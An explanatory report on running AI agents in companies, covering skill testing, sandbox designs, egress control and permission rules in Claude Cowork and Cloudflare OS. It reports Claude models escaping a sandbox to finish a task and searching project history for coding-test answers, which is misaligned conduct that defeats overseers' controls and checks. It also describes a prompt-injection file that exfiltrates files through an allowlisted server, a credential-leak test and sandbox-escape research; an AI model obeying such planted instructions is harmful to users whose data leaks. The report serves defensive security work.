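In SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks had lower pass rates with skills. The largest drops were only 7.4 points, but in some cases the cause was clear. One of the two worst-affected tasks was to schedule university exams. It allows any method that works, but its skills favour integer programming, a demanding kind of mathematical optimisation. Cheng and colleagues ran this task with a DeepSeek model in Codex, which succeeded in all three attempts without skills and ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 passed every time with the same skills. In one run its optimisation program stopped early, and the model switched to a simpler method.

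Cheng and colleagues found that on 37% of tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others. That figure probably overstates the problem, because they ran each task only three times per condition and counted a single extra failure as harm. With nine combinations, chance alone would produce some mixed results. Still, the exam example is a reason for a company to retest important skills when it changes models or sends routine work to a cheaper one.

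In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks from two benchmarks with no skill, the benchmark's own skill or a similar public one, and collected 307 cases in which a skill seemed to do harm. In 125 of these, the agent failed a task that it had completed without a skill or with a different one. In the other 182, it succeeded but used more time and more tokens, and at least one of these more than doubled. Because they collected only cases of apparent harm, their results show how skills do harm but not how often.

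In 86 of the 125 failures, a skill that looked relevant led the agent to get a required part of the task wrong or leave it out. For instance, a skill for European refunds might look right for an American order and lead the agent to apply the wrong deadline. Such mistakes are hard for an employee to catch because the agent is following the company's written procedure. Skills on the wrong topic rarely caused the failures.

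Excessive checking was the most common source of extra cost, accounting for 67 of the 182 cases. A skill might require an agent to run every test and fix every failure before it stops, which is sensible for a major change to a program but wasteful for a spelling correction. Dong and colleagues found that a skill's length contributed less to the extra cost than the additional work it prescribed. Li and colleagues recommend that skill writers state when a procedure applies and provide a simpler fallback.

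Skills from public marketplaces are less dependable than carefully chosen ones. For 23 of the tasks, Cheng and colleagues had a model read 50 candidates and pick the most relevant. The top choice raised GPT-5.5's pass rate from 36.2% to 42.0%, while the benchmark's own skill raised it to 49.3%. With the top choice, the pass rate of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 17.4% to 14.5%, a difference of only two runs out of 69. For a task that involved cleaning up laboratory results, the top choice was a medical unit converter. It worked only if the agent already knew which units the data used, and working that out was part of the task.

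A company can test its own skills in the same way. It could have an agent sort 50 old tickets, whose correct teams are known, with and without the triage skill, then compare individual behaviours as well as total scores. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) describes a skill that teaches agents a command's new name, "hf". Without the skill, agents reliably used the old name, "huggingface-cli". The skill's author can tell from such a specific difference which line of the skill changed the agents' behaviour.

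### Turning a skill into a program

Even a good skill can be a wasteful way to do a job that hardly changes, such as the morning help-desk report at Cloudflare. Jones and Carter observe that many jobs follow a known sequence of steps, and only one or two of them need judgement. Cloudflare OS can now run such a job as a workflow that uses a model only for the steps that need judgement.

Ticket triage would suit this treatment:

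1. A new ticket arrives, and the ticketing system starts the workflow.
2. Code looks up the customer's plan and checks for duplicates.
3. Code sends the ticket to a model with the urgency definitions and the list of product areas, and asks it to choose one of each.
4. Code assigns the ticket to the right team, fills in the reply template and saves the draft for a person to send.

Jones and Carter do not report a measured saving, but it could be large. Suppose an agent calls the model eight times per ticket and sends 6,000 tokens each time, because every call includes the instructions and the results so far. The agent would use 48,000 tokens per ticket, or 9.6 million a day for 200 tickets. A workflow that makes one 1,500-token call per ticket would use 300,000 a day.

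The workflow is also more predictable. Suppose the agent has to get five steps right, succeeds at each one 98% of the time, and its errors are independent. It then handles about 90% of tickets (0.98⁵) without a mistake, which leaves roughly 19 faulty tickets out of 200. If correct code does four of the steps, only the model's choice can go wrong, and the number of faulty tickets falls to about four. The code can also reject an invalid answer, such as an urgency level that does not exist, and send the ticket to a person.

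Skills can get part of this benefit by including scripts. Li and colleagues looked at the ten tasks where skills helped most, and one pattern was that the skill supplied a working script instead of only describing the method.

Code has its own weaknesses. If the company renames a product area in the ticketing system, an agent may notice and adjust, whereas a program may stop or keep sending tickets to a team that no longer exists. A support manager who could correct a sentence in SKILL.md may also be unable to read the program that replaced it, and would have to rely on an agent to change it correctly. A skill is therefore the better choice while people are still working out how to do a job. Once the steps stop changing and the job runs many times a day, they are worth turning into code.

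## How is the agent's code kept isolated?

The ticket workflow is a program that a company keeps and runs for months. Agents also write many short programs that run once, often without the employee noticing. A faulty or malicious program can damage whatever it can reach, so companies run both kinds in a sandbox.

### Why an office agent needs to run code

Suppose a finance manager wants to know which of 400 supplier contracts will renew this quarter with a price increase of more than 10%. The agent can write a program that reads all 400, compares the prices and returns only the dozen that match. The program also does the arithmetic more reliably than a model working it out in text.

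*Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* (Varda, Pai and Gupta) describes Code Mode, Cloudflare's version of this approach. It reports that giving a model a programming interface instead of a list of MCP tools can cut token use by 81%. Cloudflare sells the runtime for such code, and the word "can" suggests a favourable case, but the saving is plausible because intermediate results never enter the context window. Agents also use code to build spreadsheets and convert files.

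If the code ran like any other program on the manager's laptop, it would have all her access. It could open any document she can, use her saved logins, and reach internal websites that accept any computer on the office network.

Besides faulty code, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* covers users who request something harmful, outside attackers, and models that take harmful steps nobody requested. For example, Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions.

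One defence is to have the employee approve each command, but the employee has to be able to read commands. Even users of Claude Code, who are mostly developers, approved about 93% of requests. A sandbox instead limits what the code can reach, whether the danger comes from a mistake, a model or an attacker. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do with its access.

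### Four kinds of sandbox

Every program depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and network connections. To open a file, a program sends the kernel a request called a system call. Sandboxes differ mainly in what separates the agent's code from the kernel of the host, the computer that runs the sandbox.

The simplest method, **process limits**, is to run the program on the host and have the kernel block some of its requests. Claude Code does this with Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands can read files, but they can write only in the project folder and have no network access by default. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%.

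The program still communicates directly with the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let it take control of the whole computer. It is also hard to make the rules strict enough to protect the kernel without breaking ordinary programs, according to the documentation for gVisor, an open-source sandbox.

An ordinary container gives a program its own view of files and processes but shares the host's kernel. gVisor adds a second kernel between the program and the host's kernel, written from scratch in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. For example, if a program looks up its own process number, gVisor returns it from its own records without involving the host. An attacker would have to break both kernels to escape, and they share no code. Anthropic uses gVisor containers on its servers for code that Claude runs on claude.ai.

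A **virtual machine** has its own complete kernel. A program, the hypervisor, runs the machine and controls the few ways out of it. gVisor's developers, who offer an alternative, still call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation. But each virtual machine reserves memory and has to boot an operating system. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reduced that overhead with Firecracker, which runs stripped-down virtual machines for short jobs.

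**V8 isolates.** V8 is the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. An isolate is an instance of V8 with its own memory. One operating-system process can hold many isolates, which makes them very light, and V8 itself keeps them apart. But V8 is large and complicated, and Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors.

| Sandbox | What the code shares with the host | Start-up cost | What a flaw exposes |
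|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The kernel, and often readable files | Very little, because nothing has to boot | The employee's files, or the whole computer if the flaw is in the kernel |
| gVisor container | The hardware, and the kernel through a small set of calls | Milliseconds, according to gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* | gVisor's own restricted process, and the host only after a second flaw |
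| Virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor | A full boot, or as little as 125 milliseconds and 5 MiB of memory in AWS's launch figures for Firecracker | The host, if the flaw is in the hypervisor |
| V8 isolate | An operating-system process, along with other isolates | A few milliseconds and a few megabytes, according to Varda and colleagues | The memory of other isolates in the same process |

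Varda and colleagues say that a typical container takes hundreds of milliseconds to start and that isolates start about 100 times faster. The advantage looks much smaller beside the figures for gVisor and Firecracker. All of these numbers come from suppliers, who may not be timing the same thing. Startup speed also affects security, because operators may be tempted to reuse a sandbox that is slow to start, and one job could then read what another left behind.

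Cloudflare adds several protections because its isolates share a process. According to Cloudflare's *Security model*, a second sandbox around the process blocks all access to the file system and the network. Free-plan customers never share a process with large corporate customers, and V8 fixes usually reach Cloudflare's machines in less than a day. The processor can also give isolates different memory keys, so that code that breaks out of one isolate usually cannot read another. Cloudflare's *Safe in the sandbox* reports that this protection works 92% of the time and fails when an attacker happens to hit an isolate with the same key.

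Another danger is Spectre, a family of attacks in which a program infers secret data from side effects of how the processor works, usually by measuring time. Cloudflare therefore stops the clock while a program is running. It describes this design as resistant to the whole range of Spectre attacks, though the aim is to make them too slow to be useful rather than impossible.

eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker* reports that a research team extracted a secret from a neighbouring isolate on Cloudflare's live system at up to 12 bits per second. At that speed, a 256-bit key would take about 21 seconds to extract. The team controlled both the attacking and target programs and had planted the secret itself, so this was easier than a real theft. Cloudflare says it has since blocked the attack and found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

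### Claude Cowork on a laptop

Suppose the finance manager uses Claude Cowork on her laptop and connects a folder of supplier contracts. The agent loop runs there as an ordinary program, but the code the agent writes to compare the contracts runs in a Linux virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the virtual machine uses a hypervisor from Apple or Microsoft and has its own network filter.

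The code can reach the connected folder, some scratch space and read-only material such as skills, according to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, a guide for US government customers. The code works on the original files in the connected folder, not copies, so its changes take effect immediately. If the manager connects her entire Documents folder for convenience, she gives up much of the protection. Cowork can make a folder read-only, or let code edit files but not delete them. Administrators can restrict which folders employees may connect.

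Anthropic chose a virtual machine because it did not expect office workers to judge technical commands. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside it was allowed to make exceptions. But Cowork stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent loop to the laptop, where it can still answer the employee and help find the fault.

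Anthropic says the move had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still confines the code that Claude writes. However, the loop's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages now rely on permission checks in the app. Those checks are probably a weaker barrier than the virtual machine, since Anthropic has found that established hypervisors hold up better than software it wrote itself.

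Connectors installed on the laptop also run outside the virtual machine, partly because some need to communicate with other local programs, such as databases. According to the government guide, they run under the user's own account, so the virtual machine gives no protection against a malicious connector. Administrators can disable these connectors.

In July, the security company Armadin reported a way around the isolation and network limits of Claude Cowork's local sandbox on Windows, according to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026). Anthropic does not consider this a security issue because an attacker would already need to be running code on the computer.

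### Cloudflare OS in the cloud

Cloudflare OS runs server code in isolates. Suppose a project manager asks for a report on the engineering team's open issues:

1. The agent requests access to the project's issues, and the manager grants it.
2. The agent writes a short program. Cloudflare OS loads the program into a new isolate with outbound networking disabled.
3. The isolate receives an object that represents the project. It offers an operation for listing issues, but might offer none for deleting them.
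4. The program calls that operation. Outside the isolate, a gatekeeper checks the company's policy, uses the credential to fetch the issues and returns them.
5. The program sorts and counts the issues, and the agent receives a small table.

Security engineers call such an object a capability, because having it gives a program permission to use the resource. The program in the example cannot look for the payroll system or try to connect to it, because it cannot make network requests. If an agent builds an app with its own screen, the screen's code runs in a sandboxed browser frame with the same restriction.

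A company can give an agent's program a narrow interface that offers only the permitted operations, or give it ordinary web access and filter its requests. Varda and colleagues argue that filtering is hard to do safely, because the filter must correctly interpret every part of every request. A narrow interface avoids most of that work, but someone has to write it, and each external service needs its own gatekeeper. A company with an unusual stock-control system may have to build the gatekeeper itself.

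The other main drawback is that isolates are less flexible. The agent has to write JavaScript or use Python, which loads and runs more slowly. An ordinary Linux program, such as a specialist tool for converting engineering drawings, would not run in an isolate, though it could run in Cowork's virtual machine. Jones and Carter say Cloudflare is adding containers for software development.

Isolates are cheap for short office jobs. Varda and colleagues give a price of $0.002 per program loaded, so loading 10,000 one-off programs would cost $20, plus processing charges.

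### Controlling what leaves the sandbox

A sandbox also has to prevent code from leaking the files it can read. Egress control restricts which outside addresses the code can contact. Usually an administrator writes an allowlist, and all traffic passes through a proxy, a program that blocks every address not on the list. In Cowork's cloud sessions, the proxy is outside the sandbox, so the agent's code cannot change it. Enterprise customers start with no network access.

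Credentials need separate protection because someone who copies one could use it from another computer long after the session ends. In a cloud session, Anthropic's servers make the connector calls, and the sandbox holds only temporary tokens that expire within hours. Cloudflare's runtime can add a key to a request after the request leaves the isolate. Either way, the agent can use the connected system but cannot give the key to anyone else.

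In February 2026, Anthropic tested its own staff by having a researcher send an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude followed it in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, safeguards based on the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, such as blocking the outside address or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

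But data can still leak through an allowed address. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor disclosed such a flaw in Cowork (Willison, 2026). Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's servers because the product cannot work without them. A malicious file in an employee's folder could cause Claude to upload her other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The proxy let the files through because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

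The same weakness can affect any service that many customers share. Suppose a company allows access to a file-sharing site so that its agents can download a supplier's catalogue. Unless the rule also limits which accounts and operations agents can use, an agent could upload the company's price list to a stranger's account on the same site. Anthropic now recommends treating each address on an allowlist as permission to use every function available there.

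To fix the flaw, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that lets a request through to its servers only if it carries the token issued to that session, so code in the sandbox can no longer use an attacker's account. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot tell Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer's software.

Anthropic says its hypervisors and gVisor were dependable, while its own allowlist proxy failed. It also fixed three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic chose which failures to report, so readers can't tell from its account how often they occur. The account is still unusually detailed. Willison, who has often complained that sandbox products are poorly documented, called it "a fantastic overview".

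In Anthropic's government version, the allowlist also does not apply to web search or connectors, and Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) describes the same gap in the ordinary version. Even if a company blocked every outside address, data could still leave through a connected email account.

### Laptop or cloud

Cowork began on the desktop, but since July 2026 it has run tasks in the cloud by default, according to Android Authority's *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile* (2026). Harmonic Security, which sells help with securing AI tools, says cloud sessions are on by default for Team customers but off for Enterprise customers. Companies that already use the desktop version can still run sessions locally.

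Moving the agent from a laptop to the cloud reduces some kinds of data exposure and increases others. Each cloud session runs in a fresh sandbox that Anthropic destroys afterwards and that cannot reach the company's internal network by default. A laptop is often already connected to that network, so an agent that escapes its sandbox there could do more damage. But in a cloud session, Anthropic's servers process every file the agent opens. A local session also sends Anthropic whatever the model needs to read, but code on the laptop can search 400 contracts and give the model only the dozen relevant ones.

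The software that manages employees' computers also gives companies less control over a cloud session. According to Anthropic, device settings still apply to anything the session reaches through the desktop app. For example, disabling local connectors on a managed laptop also disables them for cloud sessions. Harmonic Security's statement that running in the cloud "removes device policy entirely" is therefore slightly too strong.

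Security teams have trouble seeing what happens inside either kind of session. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches each computer for suspicious activity. On a laptop, the virtual machine that isolates Claude's code also prevents the EDR software from seeing inside it. A cloud session runs on a computer where the company has no EDR software.

Administrators therefore depend on records that Anthropic supplies. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, an older guide, warned that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs or in the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records. Anthropic has since added Cowork to the Compliance API. According to Harmonic Security, Enterprise customers can now retrieve full transcripts, but the ordinary audit log still omits Cowork activity.

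A transcript helps an investigator reconstruct a leak afterward, but EDR software might have stopped it in progress. Live monitoring is possible with a sandbox: gVisor can stream events from inside it to an outside detection system. The monitoring gap in Cowork is therefore partly a product decision.

Cloud sessions suit unattended work better because they continue after the employee closes her computer. But the desktop app must be open and connected if a task needs a local folder or browser, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. A 6 a.m. report that uses the customer database can run while the laptop is off, but one that needs a spreadsheet on the laptop can't.

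Scheduled tasks are convenient, but nobody may be watching when one goes wrong. Harmonic Security warns that a scheduled task can repeat a harmful action every time it reads a poisoned source, and says administrators have no dedicated switch for such tasks. Starting each run in a fresh sandbox removes leftover files, but it doesn't fix the source or change the schedule.

### Harm through permitted access

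Isolation cannot prevent an agent from doing harm with access it was properly given. Suppose the finance manager's agent may update payment terms in the supplier database. It misreads a column and changes the terms for 200 suppliers from 60 days to 16, so the company pays them too early. The agent's code stays in the sandbox throughout, no credential leaks, and every change goes through a connector that the manager approved.

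Local files carry the same risk. According to Harmonic Security, Cowork requires explicit permission before it permanently deletes a file. But code with permission to edit a budget spreadsheet can ruin it without deleting anything, for example by overwriting its formulas with fixed numbers.

gVisor's developers point out that an attacker who takes over a program inside a sandbox still has whatever access the sandbox allows. In gVisor's *Security Model*, they write that a sandbox is "not a substitute for a secure architecture".

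Narrower permissions can reduce this kind of harm. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent far more widely if the agent can read a database but not change it. A read-only connector would have prevented the mistake with the payment terms, but the finance manager would have had to enter any correct change 200 times herself.

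## Whose permissions apply when people share an agent's work?

The finance manager's agent worked with her permissions. In a shared workspace, she can also share the finished report, an app, or the agent itself with colleagues, whose permissions may differ from hers. The company then has to decide whose permissions the agent uses when a colleague gives it a task, and who may see results it produced with someone else's permissions.

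### Three ways to give an agent access

Suppose a company wants an agent that answers questions about pay and holidays. The agent has to read the payroll system, which holds everyone's salary.

The simplest arrangement is a shared service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. The IT department gives this account permission to read everything any user of the agent might need. The account takes little work to set up and keeps working when employees leave. But the payroll system, for example, receives the same login no matter who is using the agent, so it cannot give the head of HR and a trainee different access.

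With delegated access, the agent has the same permissions as the person using it, or fewer. Anthropic's *Scaling workflows with Claude Cowork at your organization* describes how an administrator turns on a connector for the company and each employee then links their own account. At Cloudflare, Rhea set the rule that nobody should have more access to a system of record through AI than without it. He adds that an agent should have only the access it needs. Under both rules, the agent should be able to do only what the user may do and the job requires. For example, a head of HR who may edit salaries can give her agent read-only access to them.

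Delegation requires systems that let an agent act for a person. Cloudflare has thousands of internal apps behind its own login system, which at first admitted employees but not their agents. Cloudflare then adopted RFC 9728, an internet standard that lets agents log in on an employee's behalf. Cloudflare describes the alternative, service accounts, as insecure.

A company can also give the agent its own identity, with narrower rights than any employee has. Cloudflare's *Give every teammate and agent the right level of access* (September 2026) announced roles that limit a colleague, an automated job or an agent to individual programs on Cloudflare's platform. An agent that watches one program for errors overnight could then read what it needs without being given an engineer's right to replace the program.

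Giving an agent its own identity suits unattended work because the agent doesn't depend on one employee's account. Under delegated access, a scheduled report may stop when the employee who set it up leaves and the company closes her account. Her manager could take it over, but the agent would then run with the manager's permissions, which may be wider. However, if many people can give tasks to an agent with its own identity, they can all use its permissions. A payroll agent that can read only the payroll system could still tell a trainee what everyone earns.

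### The confused deputy

Security engineers call that last failure a confused deputy: a program with high privileges that has been induced to act for someone with fewer. The problem is much older than AI agents. MIT CSAIL's *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example in which Alice and Bob share a project folder. Before Alice emails someone a file from the folder, Bob replaces it with a link to one of her private files. Her email program follows the link and opens the private file because it runs with all of her privileges. Engineers call such privileges ambient, meaning that a program can use them without specifying which one it is using or for whom.

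Now suppose a junior analyst asks the shared pay agent, "What do the people on my team earn? I need it for the budget."

1. The agent has a service account, so it can read the whole payroll table.
2. The model judges that the request is reasonable, since budgets do need salary figures.
3. The agent queries the payroll system. The system checks the service account's permissions, which are sufficient, and returns the salaries.
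4. The agent gives them to the analyst, who could not have opened the table himself.

No one has broken into anything, and the analyst may not know that he should not have the figures. The company could add a line to the agent's skill telling the agent to discuss salaries only with HR. But that leaves the decision to a model, which may give the figures to an analyst who says HR has asked him to check them.

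With delegated access, step 3 fails because the agent uses the analyst's own permissions, and the payroll system denies access however persuasive his request was. Rhea's rule also covers agents that one employee builds and others use. Such an agent should provide access based on the user's permissions, not the builder's.

### Files that too many people could already open

Delegated access passes on a user's existing permissions, and in many companies some of those are wrong. For example, someone might create a folder for a reorganisation, perhaps with a spreadsheet of jobs to cut, share it with the whole company because that is quicker than listing names, and then forget about it. For years this does little harm, because a colleague would have to know that the folder exists and look for it.

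An agent removes that obstacle. When an employee asks, "What is planned for my team next year?", the agent searches every document he can open, finds the spreadsheet and summarises it. Security teams call the underlying problem oversharing. Anthropic says Claude can reach only what the user's existing permissions allow, but this limit does not prevent the disclosure, because those permissions include the spreadsheet.

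The scale of an agent's search matters more than the rate of permission errors. If an employee can open 200,000 documents and one in a thousand has the wrong permissions, he can open 200 that he should not see. He might never come across one while opening 20 familiar files a day, but an agent can search all 200,000 for every question. The direct remedy is to correct the permissions, preferably before connecting the agent. A company can also leave its most sensitive archives unconnected until someone has checked them.

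Not every product lets a company limit a connector to the teams that need it. According to Anthropic's rollout guide, administrators can turn a Cowork connector on or off only for the whole organisation. They can offer a finance plugin to the finance team alone, but the connector that links to the company's data warehouse is still on for everyone. Each employee's agent can read only what that employee's own warehouse account allows, so the company depends on those accounts having the right permissions.

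In Cloudflare's design guide, administrators instead build a separate portal of MCP connectors for each team, so a support agent never receives the finance tools. Cloudflare also writes most of its own connectors, even when a vendor supplies one, according to Rhea. This lets the company add rate limits by role or region, which would slow down an agent that tried to copy an entire customer list. Filters on traffic to the model can also block certain datasets from reaching an outside AI provider.

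### What Cloudflare's first version could not see

All these controls apply when an agent fetches data. They were not enough once Cloudflare's employees began sharing what their agents had made, because the first version of Cloudflare OS tracked tools but not the records behind them.

In a data warehouse, for example, one tool, "run a query", can reach hundreds of tables, so you can't tell from an agent's permission to use it whether the agent read the list of public holidays or the payroll table. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare OS goes open source* (2026) points out that an agent can also combine data from two systems and pass the result to someone with fewer permissions, leaving no trace of what it read.

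*Data Read by Agents* (2026), a developer's study of the Cloudflare OS source code, describes a typical case. An HR lead, who is allowed to read payroll data, has her agent build a dashboard of average salaries by team. She sends the link to a team manager, who isn't allowed to read that data. The agent passed every permission check when it read the payroll table because it was acting for the HR lead. By the time the manager opens the link, the agent has already read the data, so the payroll system receives no new request that it could refuse.

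Jones and Carter do not say whether any Cloudflare employee actually saw forbidden data in this way.

### Gatekeepers and the observation log

In the rebuilt version, the gatekeeper that holds the credential for a service can also apply rules specific to that service. For GitHub, where programmers store code, it can limit an agent to one project, let the agent read bug reports but not the code, hide particular fields, and require a person to approve a change before it goes into the product.

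The capability that an agent's program receives for a resource is "typed", which means it has a defined list of operations that each accept only certain kinds of input. *Sandboxing in Cloudflare Workers* (Varda, 2025) describes the underlying mechanism, in which a sandbox's capabilities normally lead back to the program that started the sandbox. That program acts as a supervisor and can pass requests on to outside services.

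Capabilities also address the confused deputy problem. Bob could exploit Alice's email program because it looked up a file by name and then used whatever privileges she had. If she had instead given it permission to read one particular file, Bob would have gained nothing by changing what the name pointed to. Similarly, an agent that holds only a capability for one project has no broader access that a colleague could misuse.

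The observation log deals with what happens after a read. *Data Read by Agents* traces the steps in the code:

1. When an agent reads something, the gatekeeper reports the resource, and the permission it requires, to a central program called the Overseer.
2. The Overseer adds the resource to a list that it keeps with the workspace.
3. When a colleague tries to open the workspace, the Overseer goes through the list and has each resource checked against that colleague's own permissions. One refusal is enough to keep them out.
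4. If colleagues are already in the workspace and the agent is about to read something that one of them may not see, the Overseer blocks the read.

The check in step 3 runs when someone opens the link, so it can reflect permission changes made since the HR lead sent it. A manager who changes departments and loses access to the old department's data also loses access to dashboards built from that data.

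The platform can also use the log to restrict what the agent does next. According to Jones and Carter, reading sensitive data can stop an agent from writing to certain places, inviting collaborators, passing work to another agent or making internet requests. Each of these could carry the data to people whom the check on opening would have excluded. Suppose an agent reads the payroll table and the HR lead then asks it to post a summary of the reorganisation in a company-wide chat channel. The platform can refuse the post without judging whether the summary mentions pay. *Data Read by Agents* found that when an agent reads a source that only the owner may read, the workspace locks, so it accepts no new collaborators and can no longer fetch public web pages.

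### The sharing rule

A formula makes the consequences easier to work out. The notation here is a paraphrase of Cloudflare's description. Let O be the set of resources that a workspace has observed, and let R(u) be the set of resources that user u may read. Then

u may open the workspace only if O ⊆ R(u).

In words, the user must be able to read everything the workspace has read. The owner must also have shared the workspace with that user.

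Suppose the HR lead's agent used three resources to build the salary dashboard.

| Resource in O | HR lead | Payroll analyst | Team manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll table | May read | May read | May not read |
| Staff directory | May read | May read | May read |
| Office budgets | May read | May read | May read |
| **May open the dashboard?** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The manager is allowed to read two of the three, but the payroll table is in O and not in his R(u), so he sees nothing. The payroll analyst gets access. If the HR lead then asks the agent to add executive bonuses, which the analyst isn't allowed to read, the Overseer blocks the read as long as the analyst is a collaborator. The HR lead can remove the analyst or build the bonus report in another workspace.

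Cloudflare OS does not check whether the dashboard reveals sensitive content. This avoids relying on a model to recognise such content, but it also means the rule can block access unnecessarily. The manager cannot open the dashboard even if its only chart shows how many people work in each office.

The platform has inherited some of this bluntness from Varda's earlier project, Sandstorm, which ran each document in its own container so that a bug in the document editor could not give a stranger access. According to Sandstorm's *security practices*, Sandstorm itself could only grant or deny access, and it relied on the app to enforce finer distinctions, such as reading but not editing.

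Unlike the stored dashboard, a live app fetches new data each time someone opens it, so the question of whose permissions apply comes up again. When Rhea shares his help-desk report as a live app, it fetches data for his colleagues through the same gatekeepers, using their own permissions. Delegated access covers this newly fetched data, while the observation log covers what the workspace has already stored.

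Employees can also share a blueprint, a copy of an app's code without its data, conversation history or credentials. *Data Read by Agents* reports that Cloudflare OS does not check the recipient's permissions when someone exports a blueprint. That is reasonable as long as the code contains no data. If the agent had copied a salary threshold from the payroll table into the code, the blueprint would include it.

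### What the log can miss

The rule protects a resource only if that resource appears in the log. If a gatekeeper fails to report a read, the recorded set is smaller than the true O, and the Overseer may admit someone it should have refused. *Data Read by Agents* finds that the central program cannot guarantee complete records, because it depends on every gatekeeper to report correctly. For example, a gatekeeper might record the first page of a long list but not the second, or omit data it returned from a temporary copy. Such omissions are a particular concern for companies that write gatekeepers for their own internal systems.

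The log also doesn't control every way data can leave the workspace. Web fetches and calls to the AI model have separate controls, according to *Data Read by Agents*, so a company that wants one policy for all outgoing data has to build it. If the HR lead emails the manager a screenshot of the dashboard, the screenshot has no log attached.

In remarks quoted by InfoQ, Varda says that with this design, no security bug in a shared app could accidentally give people access to things they do not already have. This is plausible for bugs in the app, since the platform makes access decisions outside it. But InfoQ's editor adds that other risks remain, such as a gatekeeper configured to grant too much access.

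As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of the design. *Data Read by Agents* is useful and independent of Cloudflare, but it is based on reading the code, not on attacking a running system. To test the design properly, researchers could place marked records in several connected systems, have agents carry out a few hundred ordinary tasks, and compare the observation log with each system's own record of what it returned. They could then try to open the results from accounts with fewer permissions.

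### How quickly the audience shrinks

Even with a perfect log, few people may be able to open a workspace if they need permission to read every resource it has observed. Suppose 80% of staff can read each resource, and access to one is independent of access to the others. The share of staff who can open a workspace that has observed n resources is then 0.8ⁿ, which is 51% for three resources, about 11% for ten and about 1% for 20. At a company of 1,000 people, about 107 could open the workspace with ten resources, although 800 could read any one of them.

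Real permissions are not independent, which usually means more people can open the result. Someone who may read one finance table can often read the others. If the same 800 people could read all ten resources, all 800 could open the result. The rule therefore excludes few people within a team whose members have similar access. It excludes many more when work crosses departments. A product review that draws on sales forecasts, engineering plans and legal advice might be readable only by the person who wrote it.

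The restrictions also accumulate, because a resource stays in O once the agent has read it, even if the agent opened it by mistake and used nothing from it. An agent that searches widely at the start of a task can make its work unshareable before it writes anything. Employees can reduce the problem by starting a new workspace for each job and attaching only the resources that job needs. *Data Read by Agents* recommends keeping a separate log for each file or output when departments work together, so that a sensitive read affects only the files and outputs made from it.

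If the rule blocks too many harmless requests, employees will find ways around it, probably by sharing screenshots. A company could monitor this by counting how often the platform blocks requests and checking a sample to see whether blocking them protected anything.

### Labels that follow the data

Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s under the name information-flow control. The system labels each piece of data, for example with the set of people who may read it, and works out a label for everything derived from it. When a program combines two pieces of data, only people allowed to read both may read the result.

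Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to AI agents. In their example, users A, B and C may read one document and users B, C and D may read another. Anything that an agent derives from both carries the label

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

This is equivalent to Cloudflare's sharing rule, because a user may read every resource in O exactly when that user is in the intersection of all the reader sets.

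FIDES, a system built at Microsoft, checks data labels before the agent acts. An agent may email data only if the data's label lists every recipient as a permitted reader. FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted, mainly to stop the agent from following instructions hidden in what it reads.

FIDES tracks data more finely than Cloudflare OS does. Suppose an agent reads the payroll table and the staff directory, then makes a salary chart and a phone list. Cloudflare OS adds both resources to the workspace's list. FIDES can instead store the payroll data in a variable, a named container that the main model can pass to a tool without seeing its contents. The phone list then depends only on the directory, so everyone who may read the directory may also read the phone list. If the model does look inside the variable, FIDES applies the payroll label to whatever the model writes next, because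 there is no precise way to tell which parts of a model's input influenced its output.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. With the security rules on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a simpler labelled agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. The gain came from hiding data in variables, which left the agent free to do more afterwards. With the rules off, FIDES's added complexity reduced the number of tasks it completed by 6.3%.

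Labels can also save people from having to approve harmless actions. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared FIDES with an unlabelled agent that needed approval for every consequential action. With o3-mini, the unlabelled agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without asking for approval, and FIDES completed 50.1%. Their improved version, which tells the model the rules so that it can plan with them in mind, completed 59.1%.

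Most of the researchers in both studies work at Microsoft, and they were testing their own designs on models that are now old. They also supplied the labels, whereas a company would have to derive reader sets from its own systems, where they may be out of date or wrong. The benchmark tests whether an agent can work safely for one user, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when colleagues open each other's dashboards.

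### When may a result reach more people than its sources?

Companies often want to share conclusions from data they keep private. A manager may not be allowed to see individual salaries, but perhaps he should know whether his team is over its pay budget. Security researchers use the term "declassification" for a decision to relax a label on data in this way.

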